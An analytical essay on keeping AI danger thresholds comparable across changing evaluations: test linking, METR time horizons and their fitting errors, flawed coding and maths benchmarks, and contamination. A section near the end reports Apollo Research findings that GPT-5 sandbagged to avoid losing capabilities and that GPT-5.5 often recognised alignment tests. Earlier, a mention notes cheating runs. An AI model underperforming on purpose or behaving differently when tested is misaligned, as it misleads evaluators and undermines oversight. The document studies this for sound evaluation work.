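The best protection is to keep the mix of skills constant when replacing tasks. An evaluator who retires eight troubleshooting tasks should replace them with eight others that need the same skills. Examiners do the same when they write each year's exam paper to a fixed plan of topics. In the example, if the new test had still been half knowledge and half troubleshooting, X and Y would have scored equally on it, and either model could have been used to link the two tests.

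If the mix has to change, the evaluator can link each skill separately. This requires enough anchors for every skill, and the policy has to say whether a model must reach the threshold on every skill or at least one. Statistical models with several abilities, such as the one in *Growing Pains*, can estimate the skills together, but they need a lot of data. Li and colleagues found that an earlier method fitted its data very badly, and thought this was probably because it tried to estimate up to 15 abilities from 395 models. Estimating even two abilities from ten reference models would be difficult.

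An easier check is to calculate the link separately for different kinds of reference models, such as those from different developers or those trained mainly for programming. If the resulting cut scores differ by less than the guard band, the assumption of one ability is probably good enough for this threshold. If they are as far apart as 58% and 76%, no single score on the new test is equivalent to 70% on the old one. The evaluator should then have a panel use the written threshold to set a new cut score for the new test. Until the panel finishes, using the lower figure would restrict some models unnecessarily but would be less likely to clear a dangerous one.

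## Using human working time as the scale

Every time evaluators replace a test, they have to link the new one to the old one, and each link adds error. They could instead define the threshold in a unit that exists outside any test. A threshold such as "succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours" doesn't refer to a particular set of tasks. In principle, an evaluator in 2029 could write new tasks, time people on them and apply the same threshold.

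METR has taken this idea furthest, with its time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call the general approach "capability anchoring" in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. This approach depends on the outside unit tracking how hard tasks are for AI models, and on everyone measuring the unit the same way.

### From timed people to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times people on its tasks. METR pays software, machine learning and cybersecurity professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.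 According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

The professionals are new to each task, so an hour on this scale is an hour of a newcomer's work. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and expects someone who already knew the project to be faster.

METR then runs each model six to eight times on every task and records each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, which made an enormous difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's result. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. METR gives it as

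$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task in human time. The fit finds the two values for each model that best match its passes and fails. One is $h$, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the other is $\beta$, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Similar tasks count for less, so a family of four has the weight of two unrelated tasks.

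The 50% horizon is $h$ itself. The 80% horizon is

$$h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, but $\beta$ is 1 for Model A and 0.6 for Model B. Model A's 80% horizon is 30 minutes and Model B's is 12 minutes. On an eight-hour task, though, Model A succeeds 20% of the time and Model B 30%. A threshold of "two hours" is therefore undefined without a success probability, and ranking by the 80% horizon would place Model A above Model B even if the danger lies in long tasks.

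The 50% is also an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for a given model. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. This reduces how much an attacker gains by trying again. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success on every task, three attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time. If that were true only of the mixed third, the figure would be 63%. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all fails, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

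### The change of suite in January 2026

In January 2026 METR changed its task suite and its test software together, which makes the update a good test of whether a threshold in hours stays comparable when the evaluation changes. METR left 102 of the 170 tasks unchanged, revised 53, removed 15 and added 73, for a new total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own test software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

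METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
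| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Weak models' horizons fell and strong models' rose, which fits the stretch that Costa found between the two suites. This also made progress look faster, as the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For a developer whose best model had a one-hour horizon, the expected date of reaching an eight-hour threshold, three doublings away, would have moved about 100 days earlier.

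METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Two tasks that each take a person four hours can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so the horizon depends on which tasks the evaluator picks. A threshold in hours therefore needs a description of the kinds of task it covers and their proportions, much like an examiner's plan of topics. METR's March analysis also treats the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

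### Separating the tasks from the software

To find out how much of the change came from the software, METR ran some models in both programs. The figures are again 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
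| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | Not run | Not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | Not run | Not run |

Switching to the new tasks raised o3's result by 22 minutes under the old software and 41 minutes under the new. Switching to the new software lowered it by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by three minutes on the new ones. The tasks therefore explain most of o3's rise. The comparison is cleaner for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. METR ran it on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI withdrew it, so none of its 35% fall can be due to the software.

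In a task-by-task comparison, however, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old program, and METR suspects that its harness elicited slightly better performance from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon shifted the most in minutes, from 122 to 164, but its task-by-task difference wasn't statistically significant. A few results on long tasks can change a horizon substantially, so comparing individual tasks is a better way to detect a software effect than comparing horizons.

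### Which models change sides at two hours

Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a 50% horizon of two hours or more. On point estimates, o3 is the only model in the first table that moves from below that threshold to above it, rising from 94 minutes to 121. GPT-5's increase was much larger, but it was already above the threshold at 138 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just above it on the old suite, and METR didn't include it in the January re-estimate.

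o3 would have been restricted by a margin of one minute. METR's side-by-side comparison gives 119 minutes for the same model with the same tasks and software, and at that figure o3 would not have been restricted.

The intervals support far fewer verdicts than the point estimates do. Both versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are below two hours on either suite, even at the top of their ranges. Claude Opus 4.5's whole range is above two hours only on the new suite. The ranges for Opus 4, o3 and GPT-5 include two hours on both suites, so neither suite can show with 95% confidence which side of the threshold these models are on. If the developer cleared only models whose whole range was below the threshold, it would have to restrict Opus 4 or test it further, even though its best estimate is 101 minutes.

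These ranges show how results might vary with an entirely new draw of tasks. They are appropriate for judging whether a verdict would hold on a new suite, but too wide for comparing two models that attempted the same tasks. An evaluator should compare those models task by task.

### A mistake in the fit, and choices that aren't mistakes

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curves. The calculation had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the most capable models, which fail few tasks in the suite, a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. METR reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, although the tasks, runs and human times had not changed. A 20% cut would take a model from nine hours to 7.2, below an eight-hour threshold. All the January figures above include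 the error, and a fall of 1% would put o3 back under two hours.

The slope causes problems even without the penalty. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. An evaluator using this curve could therefore judge a model to be below a threshold because it had become more reliable.

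METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the same data. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Giving all models the same slope predicted results on unseen task families best. A shared slope would also stop a few failures on easy tasks from lengthening one model's horizon, so it seems a sensible default for thresholds. The policy should name the chosen curve in advance. An evaluator that has kept the raw passes and fails can apply any later correction to every past model.

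The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public. Leaving those tasks out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from almost 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks that its predecessor often failed. This looks like contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of this kind. Whether Opus 4.6 crossed an eight-hour threshold would depend on whether those few tasks counted.

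### How well anyone knows the human times

The fit treats each task's length as exact, although the lengths are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of four. With four successful timings, the first factor shrinks to about 1.6. But METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

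Errors in the task times inflate the longest horizons, even when the errors go in both directions. The tasks with the longest estimates tend to be there partly because somebody overestimated them, so a model that solves them gets credit for too many hours. METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more noise to the times, watching how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to seven hours and 38 minutes. METR has little confidence in the exact figure and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

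Discarding failed human attempts has the opposite effect, because a task that half the people fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis with mostly AI-written code, estimates that counting the failures would raise horizons by 28–47%. It also found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

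If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is doubled but the doubling time stays the same. The trend can therefore be accurate even when the level at any given date is badly wrong, and a threshold depends on the level. A developer can reasonably use METR's trend to plan when to start testing, but a threshold of "eight hours" needs a much wider guard band than the smooth trend suggests.

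### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They used the 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and then how that difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes over most of the range, but hardly rises at all between about 2 and 30 minutes.

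Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Inside the flat stretch, a small gain in ability or a slightly better harness can multiply the horizon several times over. Two evaluators with almost identical results could report horizons of 5 minutes and 20 minutes. GPT-4's 57% fall in January was entirely within this stretch, so it may reflect a much smaller difference in measured ability than the percentage suggests.

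A threshold between 2 and 30 minutes would be unstable, and moving it from 10 minutes to 20 would barely change how strict it is. A developer who wants a warning level in that range could set it on estimated ability instead of minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to match METR's published horizons, the two were almost the same. Their explanation is that METR's straight-line fit draws on a model's results at every task length, so it may measure general ability at these tasks more than a literal number of minutes.

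The new method predicted held-out results better than METR's, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agree, so the finding doesn't undermine an eight-hour threshold. But it does make extending the scale risky, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily past 30 hours. An evaluator would have to test for another flat stretch in difficulty each time they added longer tasks.

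### Running out of long tasks

An evaluator can locate a model's horizon only if the suite includes tasks that the model fails. The new suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as "nearly saturated". Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Because that interval includes eight hours, the best estimate of 12 hours doesn't firmly establish that the model exceeds even the eight-hour threshold. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A policy with a threshold of a 40-hour working week would have required a measurement that the suite couldn't provide.

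Moving the threshold to the 80% horizon helps for a while. With $\beta$ at 0.6, a 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 95 minutes, and there are many more tasks of that length. But the 80% horizon is also the one that can double when a different curve is used, so the policy would have to specify the curve.

METR published newer measurements on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these measurements add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers judged none of the evaluations useful.

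These additions address the ceiling but also change what the suite measures. A model that is good at programming but poor at judgement could get a shorter horizon from a suite with more open-ended tasks, even with no loss of ability. Anyone applying an eight-hour threshold written for the 228 tasks should look for models that METR measured on both suites before using the new figures. Very long tasks are also expensive to time. If METR has to estimate most of their lengths, as it did for 26 of the 31 long tasks in January's suite, the top of the scale will depend on experts' guesses about how long people would take.

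### Hours of what, and whose hours

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with an eight-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of only a few minutes elsewhere. In some fields, human time may not work as a scale at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR research in which human time poorly predicted whether models could answer questions about videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of ordinary job tasks.

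A biology threshold in hours would therefore need its own tasks and timings, and a check that the longer tasks are harder for models. It would also have to count only working time, not waiting time. Growing cells takes days no matter who does it, and an evaluator who counted those days would credit a model with a long time horizon for a simple task.

Horizons may be shorter even in software when the work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve through those two figures puts the 50% horizon at a little over two hours, far below METR's corrected figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses similar data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate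 the length of tasks AI can do in practice.

He is probably right that clean, automatically scored tasks overstate what the models can do. But some of the gap may come from measuring tasks in human working hours. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, a task they finish in two hours might take METR's freelancers most of a day, and the two organisations would assign different lengths to the same work. Anyone setting a threshold in hours should state how familiar the person being timed is with the project and which tools they have. The tools matter more each year, because people timed in 2029 with AI assistants would finish today's eight-hour tasks much sooner.

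Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human sample is very small and biased. Most of METR's contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This bias is tolerable for a threshold about skilled attackers, if the policy says so, but it makes the sample a poor basis for claims about people in general.

### Scaling to the human population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using everybody as the reference group. They rate a task by the share $p$ of the world's population that could do it:

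$$\text{level} = -\log_{B}\, p$$

With a base $B$ of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. A level 3 threshold for reasoning would then mean the same thing whichever test an evaluator used, and it wouldn't change as AI models improved.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use language models to extrapolate from the people who have been tested. They give a model a test question, a description of the people who took it and the share who got it right. The model then estimates what share of a wider population would get it right. To check the method, they gave models the results of a subgroup, such as the younger participants, and had them predict the results of everyone who took the test.

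On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by an average of three to four percentage points, compared with about seven for the subgroup's unadjusted results. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results. The language models' adjustments therefore seem to have made the ordering of the questions worse on TIMSS, the more varied test.

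In both checks, a model extrapolates from part of a sample to the whole. Extrapolating to the world's population is a much longer step, and there are no true figures to compare the answers with. The levels were also uneven. Going up one level in the amount of material a task involves made success about 32 times rarer among people, while going up one level in comprehension made almost no difference. Romero and colleagues therefore calculated a separate base for each type of ability. Without that correction, "level 3" means different things for different abilities, but the correction relies on the language models' estimates.

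Danger thresholds would also be at the far end of this scale, where there is the least data. If one person in a million could carry out an attack, the task would be at level 6, and a sample of 10,000 people would most likely include nobody who could do it. School tests and puzzles can't show whether the right figure is one in a million or one in a hundred thousand. For abilities that rare, it is more practical to find the few people who have them and time their work, as METR does with its programmers.

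## Finding anchor tasks that no longer measure the same thing

Thresholds stated in hours and cut scores carried over with anchor tasks both depend on tasks keeping the same difficulty. An anchor task can stop measuring what it used to even if its wording, files and scoring program stay the same for years. This usually happens for one of four reasons, each of which leaves signs in the results.

Contamination makes an anchor easier only for newer models. Its apparent difficulty falls much more than that of the other anchors, while frozen models from before the leak score the same on it as before. The leak can also happen during the test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's warning that an agent with web access may find the original dataset or pages that republish parts of it.

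Faulty scoring often does little harm at first, because weak models fail the task anyway. As models improve, they produce correct solutions that the scorer rejects, so the anchor seems to get harder relative to the others. A useful sign of faulty scoring is that several strong models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records such a case in a public sample problem from FrontierMath, its test of very hard mathematics. The problem statement contained an error, and several models had correctly answered the problem as written.

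Saturation removes the information that an anchor task used to provide. If every new model passes it, the Rasch formula has no best estimate of the task's difficulty, because a lower value always fits a little better. The software then reports a difficulty that depends mostly on its settings.

A model that recognises a test may also deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. The anchor task then looks harder than it is, and the same model scores higher on it when it has no incentive to underperform.

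| Cause | Anchor's apparent difficulty | Likely error in the new cut score | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Falls | Too low | Models recite details of the task; older frozen models do no better than before |
| Scorer rejects correct answers | Rises | Too high | Strong models fail where weaker ones pass, or agree on a "wrong" answer |
| Saturation | Can't be estimated | Either direction | Nearly every model passes |
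| Sandbagging | Rises | Too high | Scores improve when nothing depends on them |

### What one leaked anchor does to a cut score

In the four-anchor example, Task D was the hardest anchor, with a difficulty of 2.0 on the old scale and 1.3 on the new one. Suppose its solution leaks into the newer models' training data and its new difficulty falls to −0.3, while the other tasks' difficulties stay the same. The differences between the old and new difficulties are now 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 2.3. Their median is still 0.6, but their mean rises from 0.6 to 1.0, so using the mean makes every newer model look 0.4 units more able than it is.

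| Link | Shift | Threshold on new scale | Cut score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak, mean of four anchors | 0.6 | 0.9 | 50% |
| D leaked, mean of four anchors | 1.0 | 0.5 | 41% |
| D leaked, median of four anchors | 0.6 | 0.9 | 50% |
| D leaked, mean of A, B and C | 0.57 | 0.93 | 51% |
| Models hold back on D (new difficulty 2.9), mean of four | 0.2 | 1.3 | 59% |

With the leak, a developer would needlessly restrict a model that scored 45% on the new tasks. The error in the last row is more dangerous. If the newer models sandbag on Task D, the cut score rises to 59%, and the developer would not restrict a model that scored 55%, even though it is over the threshold.

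To catch either error, the evaluator lists each anchor's old and new difficulty, takes the median difference and flags the anchors whose differences are furthest from it. Someone then reads the transcripts of the flagged tasks. A model that writes the finished solution without exploring the problem has probably seen it before. The evaluator recalculates the link without the anchors found to be defective and reports both results, in this case 41% and 51%, with the reason for each removal.

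An anchor's apparent difficulty can also change for a legitimate reason, so it matters why it changed. If new models have become much better at troubleshooting, all the troubleshooting anchors will look easier. Removing them for that reason alone would hide a real gain and change the mix of skills the link depends on.

Statistics alone may not find the problem when few models have taken the tests. With ten models on each test, a single anchor's difference has a standard error of at least about 0.9. Task D is 1.7 units from the median, so a rule that flags anchors at two standard errors would miss even this leak. With 100 models on each test, the standard error is about 0.3 and the leak is obvious. An evaluator with ten models should read the transcripts for the anchors furthest from the median, even if the rule does not flag them.

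The median also fails if most of the anchors have leaked. If B, C and D all became one unit easier, the differences would be 0.6, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7, and the check would flag A, the only sound anchor. Rerunning a frozen model from before the leak helps. If it does no better on B, C and D than before, the tasks and software probably haven't changed, and the newer models have either been exposed to the answers or improved at something those tasks share.

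Another check looks for tasks on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked six models by overall score, collected 20 answers from each model to every question, and flagged questions where the reversals were too large to plausibly be chance. They repeated this with three sets of models. The method flagged 4% to 8% of questions on MATH, a set of competition problems, which is little more than the 5% that chance alone could produce. On GPQA, it flagged 48% to 58%.

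The flagged half of GPQA may include sound questions, because a weak model that guesses among four options gets a quarter of its answers right, while a stronger one that reasons its way to a tempting wrong option gets none. The share of questions flagged also depends on which models are used. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method flagged 4% of questions with one family of models and 28% with a mixed group. Hu and colleagues did find real faults among the flagged questions they inspected, so a flagged task is worth reading before deciding whether to delete it.

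### Two coding tests with faulty tasks

In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check each fix. OpenAI built it in 2024 from an older set, and three engineers checked every problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that progress later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then audited the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

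At least 59.4% of those problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required implementation details that couldn't be inferred from the task. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct fix with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't mention.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because models struggled with them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full test. If no model could legitimately pass any of them, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and a model at 80.9% would have had only about 3 points left to gain.

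Some models passed such problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth six points on the full test. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task didn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 15 turns for each problem, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the official fix for a task when given only its ID.

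The flawed tests had therefore lowered earlier scores, while leaked solutions had raised them. OpenAI didn't estimate the net effect for each model, so nobody can recover a reliable trend from the old results alone. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. If an evaluator used these problems as anchors, a flawed problem would look too hard if the new models hadn't seen the solution and too easy if they had.

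In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. Scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the test), while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

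At most 73% of the tasks were sound by the agents' count, and 66% by the engineers'. A model that scored 80.3% must have earned at least 8 points on broken tasks by the first count, or 14 by the second. Some of those points could be legitimate, since a good solution can still pass an overly strict test. Others may come from tests that accept incomplete fixes, which the engineers picked as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The audit shows that the 57-point rise is unreliable, but not how much of it was real, because it gives no corrected scores for earlier models.

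### A correction that kept the rankings and changed the scores

Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath instead of abandoning it. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human review raised the figure to 42%. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

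*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that models ranked similarly on the new version but all scored higher, so earlier scores had understated what they could do. If no model could have scored on any faulty problem, one with 50% on the old version would have solved 86% of the sound problems. The true figure is probably lower, since some faults may not have affected the answer. Still, a developer who kept a 50% cut score after the correction would have unintentionally applied a much stricter threshold, even though the ranking of models would have looked almost unchanged.

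A corrected problem counts as a new task when linking the two versions, because a model's failure on the faulty problem is no evidence that it would fail the corrected one. The 203 problems that Epoch AI did not change could serve as anchors.

Smaller faults take less work to fix if the evaluator has kept the models' answers. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the test. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch AI regraded saved answers, and five model configurations gained credit. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch AI needed new answers and ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10%. Each problem was worth about two points. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved both, so their scores rose by about four points even though the models hadn't changed.

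### Models that recognise the test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, before OpenAI released it. Apollo created situations in which the model could see that a high score might lead its developer to remove its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports in the system card that the model still scored 99.6% on a test where it had a reason to score below 50%, and 100% on two others.

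But in 52% of the samples from the first of those tests, the model's reasoning showed moderate or strong signs that it thought it was in an alignment evaluation, compared with 0% of matching samples without the incentive to score low. Sometimes the model explicitly called the test a sandbagging or deception evaluation.

The high scores show that GPT-5.5 didn't hold back on these questions, but not whether it would have if it had believed the consequences were real, because it may have answered honestly after recognising a test of honesty. The 0% is also hard to interpret, because Apollo could only count awareness that the model put into words. The model may have taken the ordinary questions at face value, or it may have recognised them as a test and had no reason to mention it.

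*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5, the earlier model, sandbagged in some evaluations to avoid losing capabilities. If anchor tasks had triggered the same behaviour, GPT-5's scores would have been too low, and part of GPT-5.5's apparent gain would have come from less sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes sandbagging from cases where a model presents itself as safer than it is. Both can mislead an evaluator, but only sandbagging affects a link between capability tests.

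An evaluator can check whether a model is holding back by running each anchor task twice, once with a reason to score low and once without. If a new model solves 55% of the anchors with the reason and 70% without it, the 70% is the better measure of its ability. A gap is stronger evidence of holding back than equal scores are of full effort, because a model that recognised both runs as tests could hold back equally in each.

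Tracking how often models mention being tested cannot replace that comparison. The system card gives a rate of 22.1% for GPT-5.5 across Apollo's samples, up from 17.3% for a GPT-5.4 checkpoint. Forkast reports a later Apollo comparison with rates of 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint and 16% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between the two GPT-5.5 figures suggests that the rate depends heavily on the checkpoint, the scenarios or the definition. Comparing the 22.1% with the 16% would therefore understate the like-for-like fall from 43% to 16%.

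### Secret anchors and public ones

OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks and to test whether models can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Private anchor tasks are less likely to leak, but fewer people can check them for faults. All but 12 of FrontierMath's 350 problems were private, and errors in 42% of the set remained until the 2026 audit. Publishing tasks doesn't guarantee that faults are found quickly either, since SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI's audit.

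Secrecy is also rarely complete. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to much of it, while Epoch AI withholds the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared scores on the two sets to look for leaks. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Because only 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3 were withheld, a gap there would need to be about 15 points to be significant, so the comparison can't rule out a leak that added ten points to the score.

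A problem that has never leaked may still have a published shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. Running a test can also expose its problems, because a developer that hosts its own model receives every task the model is given. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through a different hosting company for this reason.

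The verdict on a danger threshold should rest on secret anchors, with public ones as a check, because the risk of leaks is serious. If the public anchors give a shift of 1.0 and the secret ones 0.6, the public ones have probably leaked. Once a secret task is out of use, the evaluator can publish it so that others can check past links, unless it is too dangerous to release.

### Extending a scale after models outgrow it

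Removing bad anchors doesn't help when the whole test has become too easy. Claude Opus and Qwen Plus scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, but their scores differed by more than 20 points on SuperGPQA, a harder successor. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) cites this example and proposes generating harder tasks as needed.

The method starts with anchor tasks whose difficulties were set using nine reference models. A new model attempts these tasks. If they are too easy for it, a search program combines simple requests with features that raise the difficulty, such as length limits or persuasive objections, until it finds tasks that the new model passes about half the time. The reference models then attempt the new tasks, 40 times each, which places the tasks on the old scale without changing the anchors' difficulties.

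Wang and colleagues built scales for four behaviours, including following detailed instructions and refusing harmful requests, and report that the method covers a broader range of models without saturation. Two ways of estimating the anchors' difficulties gave almost identical orderings in every category. This agreement suggests the calculations are sound, but it doesn't show that the generated tasks still measure the same ability. For example, adding six formatting rules to a biology question makes it harder, but most of the added difficulty has nothing to do with biology.

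The reference models also limit how far the scale can extend. If a new model is three units more able than the best reference model, a task that the new model passes half the time is one that the reference model passes about 5% of the time, or twice in 40 attempts. If the gap is five units, the reference model would most likely fail all 40 attempts, and the results would show only that the task is very hard. The evaluator then has to add stronger reference models, and each addition is another link with its own error.

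Replacing the test with a much harder one causes the same problem. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, then gave five AI models 68 unsolved problems, with a $300 budget per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%. Models can still improve a lot on the new test, but evaluators can't use four identical scores of 0% to work out how its scale relates to the old one.

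Another proposal is to get more information from tasks that models already pass. Two models may both fix a bug, one directly and the other after several wrong turns. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether an AI judge can use such differences to estimate a new model's ability. The judge compares the new model's successful transcripts with those of seven or eight reference models from the previous six months. A formula fitted to the reference models converts the judge's preferences into an estimate, which the paper then checks against the new model's results on harder tasks that the judge hasn't seen.

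Across 16 new models, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the judge did, because the baseline gave every new model the average ability of the old ones, and any method that detected progress would probably have beaten it. The typical remaining error is about half a unit. If the units match those of the four-anchor example, an error of that size would move a 50% cut score up or down by about 11 points.

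The method worked best in coding and cybersecurity. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods. Its worst failure came in early 2025, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. The judge underestimated the mathematical ability of five such models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding their reasoning from the judge roughly halved the squared error, but it remained far larger than the error for ordinary models released in the same period.

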